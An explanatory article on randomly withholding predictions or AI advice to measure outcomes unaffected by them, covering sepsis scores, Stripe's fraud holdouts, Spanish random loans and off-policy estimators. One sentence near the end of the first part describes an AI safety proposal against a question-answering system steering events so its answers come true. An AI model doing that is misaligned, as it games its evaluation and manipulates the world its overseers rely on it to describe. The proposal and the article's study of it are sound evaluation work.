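# Randomly Withholding AI Outputs to Measure Outcomes the AI Has Not Influenced

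## How advice changes the outcomes used to judge it

People usually judge a forecast by comparing it with what happens. This works badly for a medical risk score, a credit score or an AI adviser, because someone acts on the output before the outcome is known, and the action can change the outcome. Weather forecasts avoid this problem because they don't affect the weather. One remedy is to withhold a system's output in a randomly chosen share of cases and judge the system on those cases, where nobody could have acted on the output.

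*Feedback loops in intensive care unit prognostic models* (Balcarcel, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical case. A hospital uses a score to predict which ward patients with sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, will have a drop in blood pressure within six hours. When a patient's score is high, doctors give fluids and hydrocortisone at once, and the blood pressure stays stable. The hospital later checks its records and finds that fewer high-risk patients had the drop than the score predicted. The score therefore appears to exaggerate the risk, especially if the treatment worked well.

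The distortion can be large. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) simulated hospitals in which an alert raised the chance of treatment by 16 percentage points. The alert's measured sensitivity (the share of true cases it catches) was off by about 40% of its real value, and the measured share of alerts that were correct was off by about 65%, although the model had not changed. A hospital that trusted such figures might well drop a tool that was preventing harm.

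### Two outcomes, two questions

For a patient like the one with sepsis, the no-advice outcome is what happens if the hospital withholds the score, and the with-advice outcome is what happens if doctors see the score and may act on it. Each patient has only one of these outcomes, so researchers have to estimate the other from comparable patients.

Doctors who aren't shown a risk score still treat patients as they see fit, with the same drugs available. In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) take the view that a risk score should estimate a patient's risk under this ordinary practice, if nobody used the score to guide treatment.

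Researchers can test whether a forecast correctly predicted what would happen without it by comparing it with outcomes in cases where it was withheld. To test whether showing the forecast helps, they can compare those outcomes with outcomes in cases where it was shown. A forecast can pass one test and fail the other. Chislett and colleagues point out that an accurate risk score achieves nothing if doctors can't easily access it, ignore it, or have no treatment that works. A score that exaggerates everyone's risk may still help if it prompts treatment that patients needed anyway.

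A trial in Taiwan illustrates both questions. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *AI-enabled electrocardiography alert intervention and all-cause mortality*, ran a model on the electrocardiograms of 15,965 hospital patients in two randomly formed groups. In one group, physicians were warned about patients at high risk of death. In the other, physicians saw the model's output only after the trial was over, according to the news summary *Heart-Risk Model Saves Lives*. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group had died, against 4.3% in the control group, so showing the output helped. At the time, the cardiologist Topol, in *When medical AI is lifesaving*, had just reviewed 88 published randomized trials of medical AI and found none with death as its main measure.

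The high-risk patients in the same trial show why a control group is needed. Among them, 0.2% died of heart causes when physicians received the alert and 2.4% when they did not. Someone who saw only the alert group's records would conclude that the model's warnings had almost nothing to do with cardiac death. The 0.2% must represent only a handful of people, and the trial's margin of error is wide, so the exact ratio is not very reliable. Lin and colleagues correctly used the control group to check how well the score separated patients by cause of death.

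Most users of a score have no control group. They have only outcomes that followed advice, and comparing the predictions with those outcomes answers neither question. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical cancer centre that wants to give palliative radiotherapy to fewer people. The centre builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth, and stops treating patients with fast-growing tumours, who tend to die sooner. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy, so the patients who lose the treatment are the ones who would have benefited. They die even sooner, and the model now separates long from short survivors at least as well as before, even though its use has harmed patients.

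A risk score is well calibrated if, for example, about 30% of patients given a 30% risk have the event. The same paper shows that if a score is well calibrated both before and after a hospital starts using it for treatment decisions, its use did not change outcomes, so the score was useless for those decisions. A fall in accuracy after launch may therefore be a better sign than steady accuracy.

### Three kinds of contamination

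In the sepsis ward and the cancer centre, the output changed the outcome. Researchers call this performative prediction, a term that Perdomo and colleagues introduced in 2020. A prediction can be self-defeating, like the sepsis score, which prompts action that prevents the event, or self-fulfilling, when it helps to bring about what it predicts. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) gives the example of a bank that charges a higher interest rate to an applicant with a high predicted risk of default, which makes the loan harder to repay.

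Balcarcel and colleagues give another hypothetical example. A model estimates that a transplant patient with lung failure has a 9% chance of survival. The hospital reserves its artificial lung machine for patients above 10%, so this patient does not get it and dies. After the model is refitted on records full of such deaths, it gives the next similar patient a 0% chance of survival. Self-fulfilling errors are arguably the worse of the two kinds, because few people look for faults in a score that keeps turning out right.

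Sometimes a system's advice leaves the outcome unchanged but prevents it from being recorded. A lender, for example, never learns whether a refused applicant would have repaid. This is called label selection, because the system's own output determines which cases have a recorded outcome. *Avoiding Biased Clinical Machine Learning Model Performance Estimates* (Corbin, Baiocchi and Chen, 2022) studies it with a model that advises doctors not to order a blood test when the result is easy to predict. If the doctor takes the advice, the patient's sodium level is the same but nobody measures it, so the easy cases drop out of the record and leave only the hard ones.

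Corbin and colleagues simulated how much this can distort a model's measured AUROC, the chance that the model ranks a randomly picked case with the event above a randomly picked case without it. A model whose true AUROC was 0.84 scored 0.68 when hard cases were more likely to enter the record, and 0.91 when easy cases were. When they simulated launching models trained on Stanford hospital records for three common blood tests, the apparent AUROC was up to 20% below the true one. They remark that a gap of this size could lead a data science team to scrap a working project.

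Advice can also influence the person who judges the AI's output. Many AI systems are checked against a human reviewer's opinion rather than an event such as a death or a default, and a reviewer who has seen the AI's answer tends to move towards it. *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara, 2025) reports an experiment in which 410 annotators tagged quotes from community conversations in New York and Boston by theme. Some worked unaided, and others saw tags suggested by GPT-4 or Llama. The suggestions saved no time, but annotators accepted enough of them to shift the overall distribution of tags. The models scored significantly higher when the assisted tags served as the answer key. Carelessness does not seem to explain this, because annotators with suggestions did about as well as the others on simple comprehension checks.

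Contaminated judgement has a simple remedy that the other two kinds lack. In *WhoSaidIt*, a 2026 project on classifying speakers' attributes from text, annotators record their own judgement before they see the model's output. Every item gets an independent label, and the output is delayed only briefly. This does not work for outcomes like blood pressure, because a doctor cannot wait for the illness to run its course before looking at the score, so the output has to be withheld in some cases.

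### Refitting a score on its own results

Self-defeating predictions do further damage when a hospital refits its score, meaning it re-estimates the score from recent records. The following example shows how, using illustrative numbers and a setting based on *Optimal sizing of a holdout set for safe predictive model updating* (Haidar-Wehbe et al., 2022).

Take a group of similar patients whose untreated risk is 50%. The higher the risk that the score reports, the more treatment doctors give, and every ten points of reported risk take eight points off the actual risk. Writing r for the reported risk:

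actual risk = 0.5 − 0.8r

The original score, fitted before anyone acted on it, predicts a 50% risk. Doctors respond by treating patients, and the actual risk falls to 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5, or 10%. The hospital refits the score on that year's records, and the new version predicts 10%. Doctors now see little reason to treat, and 42% of the patients have the event. The next version therefore predicts 42%, and so on.

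| Version of the score | Reported risk | Events when doctors see the score | Events in the withheld arm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 50% | 10% | 50% |
| First refit | 10% | 42% | 50% |
| Second refit | 42% | 16% | 50% |
| Third refit | 16% | 37% | 50% |
| Fourth refit | 37% | 20% | 50% |

Each swing is a fifth smaller than the one before, and the reported risk settles where it matches the actual risk. Solving r = 0.5 − 0.8r gives r = 0.5/1.8, or about 28%. The score then passes every routine check, because it reports a 28% risk and 28% of patients have the event. But the untreated risk is still 50%, and doctors are treating these patients as though it were 28%. A score that continued to report 50% would fail the check every year but hold the event rate at 10% (leaving aside the cost of the extra treatment).

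*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2020) proves a general version of this, under the favourable assumptions that the fitting is perfect and nothing else in the world changes. Repeated refitting then either settles on a score that correctly predicts its own effect or ends up alternating between two values indefinitely. It alternates when the slope of the response is −1 or steeper at the balance point. The hospital example settles because its slope is −0.8. With a slope of exactly −1, the reports would have alternated between 50% and 0%.

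The last column of the table shows the withheld arm, the randomly chosen patients whose doctors do not see the score. Each year, half of them have the event, regardless of the scores shown for other patients. A hospital that refits the model on those patients alone will estimate the risk at 50% from the first refit onward, apart from chance error due to the small sample.

### Why the choice of cases must be random

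The withheld arm gives accurate results only if its patients resemble everyone else, and only random selection ensures this for traits nobody has recorded. Chislett and colleagues consider asking for volunteers and conclude that a score refitted on them would work poorly for the whole population, because volunteers differ from other patients in ways that later adjustment cannot fully correct. Letting doctors choose would be worse, because they would presumably keep the score for the patients who worry them and go without it for the rest.

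The score did not influence records from before its launch, but those records become a worse comparison as the population ages and treatments improve. After a few years, nobody can tell whether a difference between old and current outcomes comes from the score or from these other changes. Randomly withholding the score for some current patients avoids this problem because they are treated during the same period as the patients they represent.

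The random draw that decides whether to withhold an output should happen after the system has computed the output, and should not depend on it. Computing first records the prediction, so the evaluator can compare it with the outcome that occurs without advice. It also prevents anyone from preparing the withheld cases differently from the others. The draw should ignore the output because if a cautious hospital always showed scores above 60%, believing it unsafe to hide them, the withheld group would include no patients from the range where errors matter most. Corbin and colleagues build the draw into the alert. The model computes a probability, and if that probability would trigger an alert, a random number decides whether the alert appears.

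Judging a score by patients whose doctors saw it and did not treat them can mislead, because doctors often leave patients untreated for reasons that are not in the record. Suppose that a score gives each of a hundred patients a 50% risk and is right on average. Fifty of them look ill at the bedside and have a risk of 80%; the other fifty look well and have a risk of 20%. Doctors treat the first fifty. Among the untreated, 20% have the event, so an analyst who relies on them will conclude that the score overstates risk by 30 percentage points.

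Statistical adjustment for treatment has the same problem. Ansari and colleagues explain that it assumes treated and untreated patients are interchangeable after accounting for the model's other variables, which is rarely true of published prediction models. Adjustment can even make the problem worse, because the sickest patients are more likely to be treated, so treatment enters the model as a sign of higher risk.

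Deliberate randomization also makes the probabilities known. A case's propensity is the probability that the system would take the action it took in that case. If a hospital randomly withholds 5% of alerts, each withheld alert has a propensity of 0.05, and nobody has to estimate it from doctors' habits.

Inverse-propensity weighting reconstructs the full population from the observed cases. Each observed case counts 1/propensity times, where propensity is the probability that its outcome is observed, so that it also represents similar unobserved cases. Suppose 400 of 1,000 planned blood tests would trigger an alert, and the hospital withholds 20 of those alerts. Each of those 20 results counts 20 times, and each of the 600 tests that triggered no alert counts once, for a total of 1,000. In simulations by Corbin and colleagues, this method recovered the true AUROC at every withholding rate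 they tried, though the estimates varied more as the rate approached zero.

### Where the remedies part

People who agree on this problem still disagree about how to solve it. Some favor a dedicated withheld arm with a deliberately chosen withholding rate, and accept that a few people will go without advice. Others would rather reuse randomness that a system has already logged for other reasons. Ansari and colleagues prefer to estimate the effect of treatment separately and subtract it, partly because they are troubled by withholding a tool that has become standard care. Their method requires the untestable assumption that no unrecorded factor affects both treatment and outcome. Another group gives up the no-advice outcome as the target and looks for stable predictions, which are still correct after people have reacted to them. The 28% in the example is a stable prediction, and it shows why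 this kind of correctness does not satisfy everybody. Fybish and Susnjak report a related disagreement over whether to counteract a prediction's influence or put it to good use. An AI safety proposal addresses the concern that a question-answering system might learn to steer events so that its answers come true. Under this proposal, some answers are hidden at random, and the system is rewarded only for those. The remaining disputes are over how many cases an evaluator must withhold, whether those cases are really free of the AI's influence, whether withholding is fair to the people in them, and whether any such design would work with a very capable adviser.

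## The case for withholding output from a random few

Companies that process card payments have deliberately let some suspicious payments through for years. *Software and Methods for Risk and Fraud Mitigation* (2012), a patent application, describes a control group of transactions in which a processor can count the payments that a fraud rule would have declined. Sardine, which sells fraud-prevention software, says the typical control group is a random 1% of traffic. Those payments go ahead without rules, model-based refusals or manual review, which Sardine admits everyone finds slightly uncomfortable.

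In *Counterfactual Evaluation of Machine Learning Models*, a 2018 talk about fraud detection at the payments company Stripe, Manapat explains why a company would tolerate randomly withholding its model's output. Stripe's model gives each payment a fraud score, and in Manapat's example the company blocks every payment that scores above 50. When a fraudulent payment goes through, the card's owner eventually disputes it, sometimes two months later, and Stripe learns that it was fraud. A blocked payment never leads to a dispute, so nobody finds out whether it was fraud.

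Manapat describes a team that trains a model on 2013 payments, gets good test results and starts using it to block fraud. A year later the team trains a new model on 2014 payments, with the same features and algorithm, and the results are much worse. The first model had been blocking the fraud it detected best, so the second had to learn from what was left. Fraudsters also adapt, but Manapat doesn't think that explains such a large drop.

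The team also doesn't know how many of the blocked payments were legitimate, or what would happen if it responded to a merchant's complaints by blocking only payments that score above 70. To answer these questions, it needs to know how the payments would have turned out with no blocking.

### Letting one blocked payment in twenty through

Stripe's first solution was to let through each payment that scored above 50 with a probability of 5%. Manapat illustrates the arithmetic with a million made-up payments. The 900,000 that score below 50 all go through, and 10,000 of them turn out to be fraudulent. Of the 100,000 that score above 50, Stripe lets 5,000 through, and 4,000 of those turn out to be fraudulent.

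Precision is the share of blocked payments that are fraudulent. The 5,000 payments are a random sample of those the rule would block, so the estimated precision is 4,000/5,000, or 80%.

Recall is the share of all fraud that the rule catches. Each payment let through stands for 20 like it, because 1/0.05 = 20, so the estimated amount of fraud above 50 is 4,000 × 20 = 80,000. Adding the 10,000 frauds that scored below 50 gives 90,000 in total, and recall is 80,000/90,000, or 89%. (This describes the rule as designed. While the scheme runs, 4,000 of those 80,000 frauds succeed, which is the price of the information.)

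The same weights also work for training the next model. Payments that scored below 50 get a weight of 1, and payments allowed only because of the random draw get a weight of 20, so the new model learns from roughly the mix of payments that would exist without the old model.

The practitioners' best argument is that this arithmetic doesn't require anyone to work out why some high-scoring payments are honest, or to list everything that influences fraud. The draw depended only on the score, which is in the log, and Stripe set the 5% itself.

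### Fewer exceptions at the highest scores

Letting through a flat 5% of payments at every score above the threshold wastes money. A payment that scores 100 is almost certainly fraud, so letting it through is expensive and the company learns little. It learns more from a payment that scores 51, where the model is close to guessing. Manapat suggests imagining that the risk team has a monthly budget of $10,000 for fraud it deliberately lets through, and asking where to spend it. Under Stripe's later scheme, most of the budget goes to payments just above the threshold. A payment's chance of going through falls as its score rises, to perhaps one in 1,000 or one in 10,000 at a score of 100.

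For each payment, the system logs the score, the chance it had of going through, what the ordinary rule would have done and what the system did. The weight is again 1 divided by the chance. Manapat works through a tiny example:

| Score | Chance of going through | Action | Outcome | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 1 | Allowed | Honest | 1 |
| 45 | 1 | Allowed | Fraud | 1 |
| 55 | 0.30 | Blocked | Unknown | None |
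| 50–62 | 0.25 | Allowed | Honest | 4 |
| 65 | 0.20 | Allowed | Fraud | 5 |

The estimate excludes the blocked payment and uses the other four. The rule "block above 50" would stop the payments with weights 4 and 5, a total weight of 9. Only the payment with weight 5 is fraud, so precision is 5/9, or 0.56. The total weight of fraud across all scores is 1 + 5 = 6, and the rule would catch 5 of it, so recall is 5/6, or 0.83. Without weights, precision and recall would both have been one half.

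The same four rows also give results for rules that Stripe has never used:

| Rule | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| Block above 40 | (1 + 5)/(1 + 4 + 5) = 6/10 = 0.60 | 6/6 = 1 |
| Block above 50 | 5/(4 + 5) = 5/9 = 0.56 | 5/(1 + 5) = 5/6 = 0.83 |
| Block above 62 | 5/5 = 1 | 5/(1 + 5) = 5/6 = 0.83 |

On these rows, raising the threshold to 62 would avoid blocking honest customers without missing any more fraud. Four payments are too few to draw a conclusion from, but Stripe had millions.

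The team can test a new model in the same way, by rescoring the logged payments with it, picking a threshold and adding up the weights. Manapat considers this the main advantage over an A/B test, which sends part of the live traffic to each of two systems and compares the results. *TRIDENT-Seq* (Han, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) reports such a comparison at the payments company Ant International. When both systems intervened on the same share of payments, recorded chargeback losses were 37.7% lower with the new model than with the old one. That is a good reason to switch, but a comparison of losses doesn't show how many of the blocked customers were honest, or how a third model would have done.

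Stripe's scheme ran into two problems. The arithmetic requires payments to be independent, but a fraudster whose card is declined may try it ten times in a row. Manapat's solution is to make one random draw for each checkout session and allow or block every attempt in it. The steep curve caused the second problem. A payment let through with a probability of one in 10,000 has a weight of 10,000, so when Stripe tracked precision and recall over a rolling 90 days, the figures jumped each time one such payment entered or left the window. A flatter curve makes the figures steadier but lets more fraud through.

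The downward slope suits payments because blocking a payment hides its outcome. Insurers have the reverse problem, since they discover fraud only in the claims they investigate. *Consistency of Selection Strategies for Fraud Detection* (2025) recommends that insurers choose claims to investigate at random, with probability proportional to the predicted chance of fraud, rather than simply taking them from the top of the list. The insurer is then most likely to learn the outcomes of the claims most likely to be fraudulent, but still has some chance of learning the others. The recommendation rests only on theory so far. Testing it on real records would require claims investigated at random, which insurers who work from the top of the list don't have.

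### Random loans in Spain

A lender might try to avoid the deliberate losses by estimating the missing outcomes statistically. Kozodoi, Lessmann and colleagues (2024), in *Fighting Sampling Bias*, could check how well that works because the online lender Monedo had approved some loans at random. Of the 59,593 applications for small loans in Spain in their data, Monedo approved 1,967 (about 3.3%) at random. Among these randomly approved borrowers, 66% fell at least three months behind on payments, compared with 39% of those accepted in the normal way.

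Kozodoi and colleagues trained a scoring model on ordinary accepted loans. Without using the random loans, they predicted by several methods how well the model would perform on all applicants, then checked the predictions against the random loans on four measures. One was AUROC, which here reflects how well the model separates bad borrowers from good ones. Judging the model on accepted loans alone gave a typical AUROC error of 0.123. Reweighting those loans to resemble the full set of applicants, using estimated weights, gave a slightly larger error of 0.128. Reweighting helped somewhat on the two measures that concentrate on the safest applicants, and Kozodoi and colleagues consider these measures the most important for lenders' decisions.

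A third method came closer on all four measures, with an AUROC error of 0.011. It fills in the rejected applicants' unknown outcomes many times, guided by their existing risk scores, and averages the results. A lender with a method this good could perhaps manage without random loans, which is a fair point against withholding. But the random loans showed that this method worked well and that reweighting, which seems just as reasonable, barely helped. Without random loans of its own, a lender in another market would have to assume the method works there too.

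Such samples are rare, and Kozodoi and colleagues know of only one earlier group of studies, from the 2000s, with comparable data. They are probably rare because of the cost. About 1,300 of Monedo's random loans went bad, whereas roughly 770 would have if the same number of borrowers had come through the normal process.

Mistakes do less harm on a video app. *ConAlign* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a scheme at the Chinese video platform Kuaishou. Each time the recommender builds a list, there is a small fixed chance that the system will pick one video uniformly at random from the entire pool and insert it at a random position. Kuaishou had earlier run random insertions for two weeks to produce a research dataset. The new scheme is permanent, and the company keeps the probability low enough that users barely notice.

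The responses to these videos train a second model, which also uses a model trained on ordinary viewing and determines the final recommendations. In live tests, the new system increased long-term engagement and the variety of users' interests. The architecture also changed, so the random videos may not account for all of the gain. And each random video still appears among others that the recommender chose, so the data measure how much people like that video but not what they would watch without a recommender. To learn that, a platform would have to withhold recommendations from some users for a long time, as Twitter did.

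### Withholding an alert

Stripe's model blocks payments by itself, so withholding its action lets the payment go ahead. A medical alert is only advice to a doctor, who may well take the suggested action even if the hospital withholds the alert. The withheld cases therefore show what happens under ordinary care, not what happens to untreated patients.

Corbin and colleagues applied Stripe-style weighting to alerts about laboratory tests. They built three models, one each for hematocrit (the proportion of red cells in the blood), troponin I (a sign of heart damage) and sodium. They trained each model on 40,000 Stanford tests from 2015 to 2018 and evaluated it on 10,000 tests from 2020. An alert would advise the doctor not to order a test if the model put the probability of an abnormal result above, for example, 90% or below 10%.

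Next they simulated a launch by deleting the result of every test that set off an alert, except for a random 5% in which they withheld the alert. They repeated this 1,000 times at each setting as they lowered the upper cutoff from 99% to 51%. The AUROC shortfall of up to 20% came from using the surviving results without weighting them. When they counted each withheld alert 20 times, the estimate matched the true value at every cutoff.

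As the cutoff fell and alerts became more common, the error first grew and then shrank. At the lowest cutoffs, almost every test set off an alert, so the remaining results were mostly the randomly withheld ones, which are a fair sample even without weights.

The study used real patients and test results, but it simulated both the launch and the doctors' perfect compliance. No hospital withheld any output. The study shows that the weighting works when the draw goes as planned, but not whether a busy hospital would carry out the draw properly.

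In practice, doctors override some alerts, and the tests in those cases also produce results. Corbin and colleagues advise against estimating how often doctors comply and weighting these results accordingly, because compliance probably depends on facts about the patient that are missing from the record.

Suppose doctors receive alerts advising against a test for 200 patients. In 100 of these patients, the doctor sees something worrying and orders the test anyway for 80; 20% of this group would have an abnormal result. In the other 100, the doctor orders the test for only 20, and 5% would have an abnormal result. The hospital ends up with 100 results, of which 16 + 1 = 17 are abnormal. Because doctors overrode half of the alerts, the analyst counts each result twice and concludes that 17% of the 200 patients would have an abnormal result. If all 200 had been tested, 25 results would have been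 abnormal, or 12.5%.

If the worrying sign were in the record, the analyst could get the right answer by weighting the two groups separately, but if only the doctor knows about it, the data can't reveal the error. Withholding 5% of the alerts would produce only ten results, but on average 12.5% of them would be abnormal, regardless of what the doctors had noticed. Corbin and colleagues therefore treat overridden alerts as missing, even though the hospital has the results.

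### Alerts withheld in Nairobi

Clinics have since withheld AI advice from live care on a much larger scale. Penda Health, a chain of clinics in Nairobi, uses AI Consult, a tool in which a language model checks a clinician's notes during the visit and shows a green, yellow or red signal. *AI-based Clinical Decision Support for Primary Care* (Korom, Kiptinness et al., 2025), a study by Penda and OpenAI, covers 39,849 visits in early 2025, when a random half of the clinicians had the tool. Outside physicians rated a sample of 5,666 visits without knowing which had involved the tool. Clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors.

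The tool also ran for the clinicians in the control group, but logged its signals without showing them. Penda tracked how often a visit ended with a red signal unresolved, and in the first month the rate was only slightly lower among clinicians who could see the signals. Penda checked the red signals, found them generally sound, and concluded that clinicians were often ignoring them. It began coaching its staff, and the rate came down. Penda could not have compared the two groups this way if it had switched the tool off for the control group.

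Fewer recorded errors do not necessarily mean healthier patients. A second trial at Penda later that year measured health directly. In *Generative AI-enabled clinical decision support system in primary care*, Agweyu, Mwaniki and colleagues followed 9,691 patients of 103 clinicians, about half of whom had the tool. Treatment failed within 14 days for 2.2% of patients in the AI group and 2.0% in the group without it. After adjustment for differences between clinics and clinicians, the estimate favored the tool, but it was compatible with anything from a 45% reduction in the odds of failure to an 8% increase.

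Experts in that trial rated about 92% of 1,000 red alerts as mostly or definitely safe and appropriate, and they judged that clinicians with the tool wrote better notes. Any benefit to patients was still too small for the trial to detect, though someone who saw only the alerts and notes would have expected a larger one.

Both trials randomized clinicians rather than visits. Agweyu and colleagues explain that a clinician can't realistically switch between having the tool and not having it, because what they learn from it in one visit would affect the next. Randomizing 103 clinicians provides much less information than independently randomizing 9,691 patients would.

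Other trials also compute the hidden output for the control group. *Machine Learning Prediction and Reducing Overdoses With Electronic Health Record Nudges (mPROVEN)*, a trial protocol covering 181 primary care practices, assigns some of them to usual care with no risk flags. Patients there join the trial at the visit where an alert would have appeared, so the trial compares high-risk patients with flags to high-risk patients without them. Trials can also randomize individual patients. *A Case Report in Using a Laboratory-Based Decision Support Alert* (Barnado, Moore and colleagues, 2025) describes an alert at Vanderbilt that no doctor sees. The alert finds patients with a positive antibody test and randomizes them into a study of whether a risk model speeds up the diagnosis of autoimmune disease.

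### Running a model silently before launch

The easiest way to get outcomes that a model has not influenced is to run it before anyone can see its output. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* describes a London hospital whose computers predicted the length of stay for 1,052 admissions over six months in 2024. The hospital stored the predictions where clinicians could not see them, and researchers compared them with the actual stays. Because the output is hidden in every case, this method needs no random draw, and no patient is denied help that others receive.

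Silent running also catches software faults. Before a trial described in *Development to implementation to evaluation*, the team checked 25 silently classified patients by hand. Four were missing vital signs, and the records system had filled in zeros and classified the patients anyway. The team corrected this, checked another 25 and found no errors.

A silent period can't show whether the advice helps, since nobody receives it. It also ends at launch, after which its results go out of date like any other records from before launch.

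Running a model without showing its output is less informative when an older system is already live. *Towards Generalizable and Efficient Large-Scale Generative Recommenders* (2026) reports a week-long test in which a new recommender ran this way for a million users. The old recommender still chose what to show them and so influenced what they watched, while the new one had no effect. The researchers therefore make no claim about how much viewing the new model would cause.

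A payments company has the same difficulty. If it silently tests a new fraud model behind one that is already blocking payments, the blocked payments still have no outcome, so the company can't measure how much of the fraud among them the new model would have caught. It can learn those outcomes only by letting some of the payments through. Manapat advises teams to decide how they will do this before they launch their first model, because a team that starts blocking without a plan will later be unable to evaluate that model or train a sound replacement.

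## The case for reusing logged randomness instead of a dedicated holdout

Many systems already make some choices at random, such as which ad to show or how to word a reminder. If the system logs the probability of each choice, an evaluator can use the log to estimate how a different rule would have performed. Supporters of this approach see little need for a dedicated group of people who go without the system's output, because evaluators can use one log to answer many questions, including some that nobody had thought of when the system recorded it.

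*Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* (2012) sets out the approach for systems that place ads. Engineers can run an experiment to learn how such a system will perform with a new scoring model. They can also use the data they already have to estimate how the system would have performed if it had used the new model when it collected that data.

Engineers can test some systems by replaying stored data. For example, they can run a new image classifier on old photographs and count its mistakes, because the classifier's output doesn't change what the photographs show. Replaying doesn't work for an ad system, because the stored data don't show whether a user would have clicked on an ad that never appeared. But engineers can reweight the results for ads that did appear, much as Stripe reweights the suspicious payments it lets through.

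### One log, many rules

A policy is a rule that assigns a probability to each available action in each case. Off-policy evaluation uses data logged under one policy to estimate how another would perform.

Suppose a health app reminds 1,000 similar patients to take their medicine. For each patient, it randomly chooses message A with probability 90%, message B with probability 8%, or no message with probability 2%. The log might look like this:

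| Action | Propensity | Patients | Kept taking the medicine |
|---|---|---|---|
| Message A | 0.90 | 895 | 716 |
| Message B | 0.08 | 80 | 56 |
| No message | 0.02 | 25 | 15 |

To estimate what would happen if every patient received message B, the evaluator counts each patient who received it 1/0.08 = 12.5 times. The estimated share who keep taking the medicine is 56 × 12.5/1,000, or 70%. For a policy of sending no messages, the evaluator counts each of the 25 patients 50 times, and the estimate is 15 × 50/1,000, or 75%.

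In general, let p(a|x) be the propensity of action a in case x under the policy that produced the log, and let q(a|x) be the probability of the same action under the new policy. Each logged case gets the weight w = q(a|x)/p(a|x) for the action that the system took. With r for the outcome, the inverse-propensity estimator is the average weighted outcome over all n cases:

estimate = (w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ)/n

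This estimator is unbiased, which means that it is right on average over many repetitions of the random draw. To see why, take a single case x and let r(x,a) be the average outcome there after action a. The system takes action a with probability p(a|x), so the weighted outcome in this case is on average

Σ p(a|x) × [q(a|x)/p(a|x)] × r(x,a) = Σ q(a|x) × r(x,a)

where both sums run over all the actions. The p's cancel, and the right-hand side is the average outcome under the new policy. Since this holds in every case, it also holds for the average over cases.

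As with Stripe's payments, the same log can be used to evaluate any number of policies. *Making Contextual Decisions with Low Technical Debt* (2016) describes the Decision Service, a system in which the data needed to compare K policies grows only with the logarithm of K. Going from 10 candidate policies to 1,000 takes about three times as much data, whereas separate A/B tests would need at least a hundred times as much. This assumes that the system that produced the log had a reasonable probability of choosing every action the candidates might take.

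### Reducing the noise

An unbiased estimate can still be far off in any one log. Only 60% of the patients without a message kept taking their medicine, but the estimate for them was 75% because the draw happened to leave 25 patients without a message instead of the expected 20. If all 25 had kept taking their medicine, the estimate would have been an impossible 125%.

The self-normalized estimator fixes this by dividing by the total weight instead of the number of cases:

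estimate = (w₁r₁ + … + wₙrₙ)/(w₁ + … + wₙ)

In the example, it gives 750/1,250, or 60%. The result always lies within the range of the observed outcomes and is usually much less noisy, but it has a small bias that shrinks as the log grows.

The estimator is riskier when an algorithm uses it to search for the best policy. *Multi-Objective Recommendation via Multivariate Policy Learning* (2024) explains that such a search can raise the estimate by moving the new policy to the edge of the logged data or beyond it. This shrinks the total weight in the denominator, so the estimate rises even though less evidence supports it.

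Another way to reduce the noise is to add a model that predicts the outcome of each action. An evaluator who trusts the model completely can simply average its predictions for the new policy, which is known as the direct method. The doubly robust estimator starts from the same predictions and corrects them with the logged outcomes:

estimate = average over all cases of [r̂(x,q) + w × (r − r̂(x,a))]

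Here r̂(x,a) is the model's prediction for the action the system took, and r̂(x,q) is its average prediction for the actions the new policy would take. Suppose the model predicts a 70% success rate without a message. That implies 17.5 successes among the 25 patients, but there were only 15, a shortfall of 2.5. Multiplying by the weight of 50 and dividing by 1,000 gives a correction of −12.5 percentage points, so the estimate is 57.5%. This is much closer to 60% than the plain estimator's 75%, even though the model was wrong by ten points.

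Dudík, Erhan and colleagues (2015), in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization*, show that the bias of this estimator depends on the product of the errors in the propensities and the outcome model. If the true propensities are 10% below the recorded ones and the model is ten points too high everywhere, the bias is about one point. The direct method would be off by the full ten points, and the inverse-propensity estimator by 10% of the true outcome, or six points if the true rate is 60%. The estimator is called doubly robust because the bias disappears if either the propensities or the model is exactly right, but it offers little protection when both are badly wrong.

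When the propensities are exact, the outcome model affects only the noise. If the true rate without a message is 60%, then by Dudík and colleagues' formula the plain estimator needs about 2.4 times as many cases as the doubly robust one to reach the same precision. Removing the model's remaining ten-point error would hardly help further, because nearly all the noise left comes from unpredictable differences between patients who look alike in the log. Only more patients without a message can average out that noise.

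Dudík and colleagues tested the three methods on nine standard classification datasets, where the correct answer for every example is known. They treated each possible label as an action, revealed the result of only one randomly chosen action per example, and used those results to estimate a classifier's error rate. Over 500 repetitions, the direct method had by far the largest bias, and the doubly robust estimates were closer to the true error rate than the inverse-propensity ones.

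Real logs rarely come with a known answer, so researchers value datasets collected under random recommendation. *Bounding System-Induced Biases in Recommender Systems with A Randomized Dataset* (Liu, Cheng and colleagues, 2023) describes such datasets. For each request, the system picks items at random from all the candidates instead of using its model. Researchers can then train a method on ordinary data and test it on the random data to see whether it removed the bias. The random loans in Spain allowed the same kind of test for credit scoring. These datasets are small because users mostly see things they don't want and the platform loses money.

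### An action missing from the log

Each of these weights divides by a propensity, so the propensity can't be zero. The overlap condition requires that if the new policy might take an action in a given case, the logging policy had some chance of taking it in that case too. Where this condition fails, the log has no outcomes to reweight, and the evaluator must rely on a model's extrapolation from other actions or cases.

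An evaluator who doesn't want to extrapolate can report a range. *Counterfactual Reasoning and Learning Systems* sets any weight above a chosen limit to zero, then works out how much the dropped cases could have changed the result. The fifth-largest weight in the data has worked well as the limit, although in theory it should be chosen beforehand. The same reasoning applies to cases with no overlap. Suppose a hospital always shows an alert to the doctors of its riskiest 30% of patients and randomly withholds some alerts for the rest. Among the rest, 20% have the event when the alert is withheld. The no-advice event rate for all patients must then lie between 14%, if none of the riskiest patients would have the event, and 44%, if all of them would, no matter how much more data of the same kind the hospital collects.

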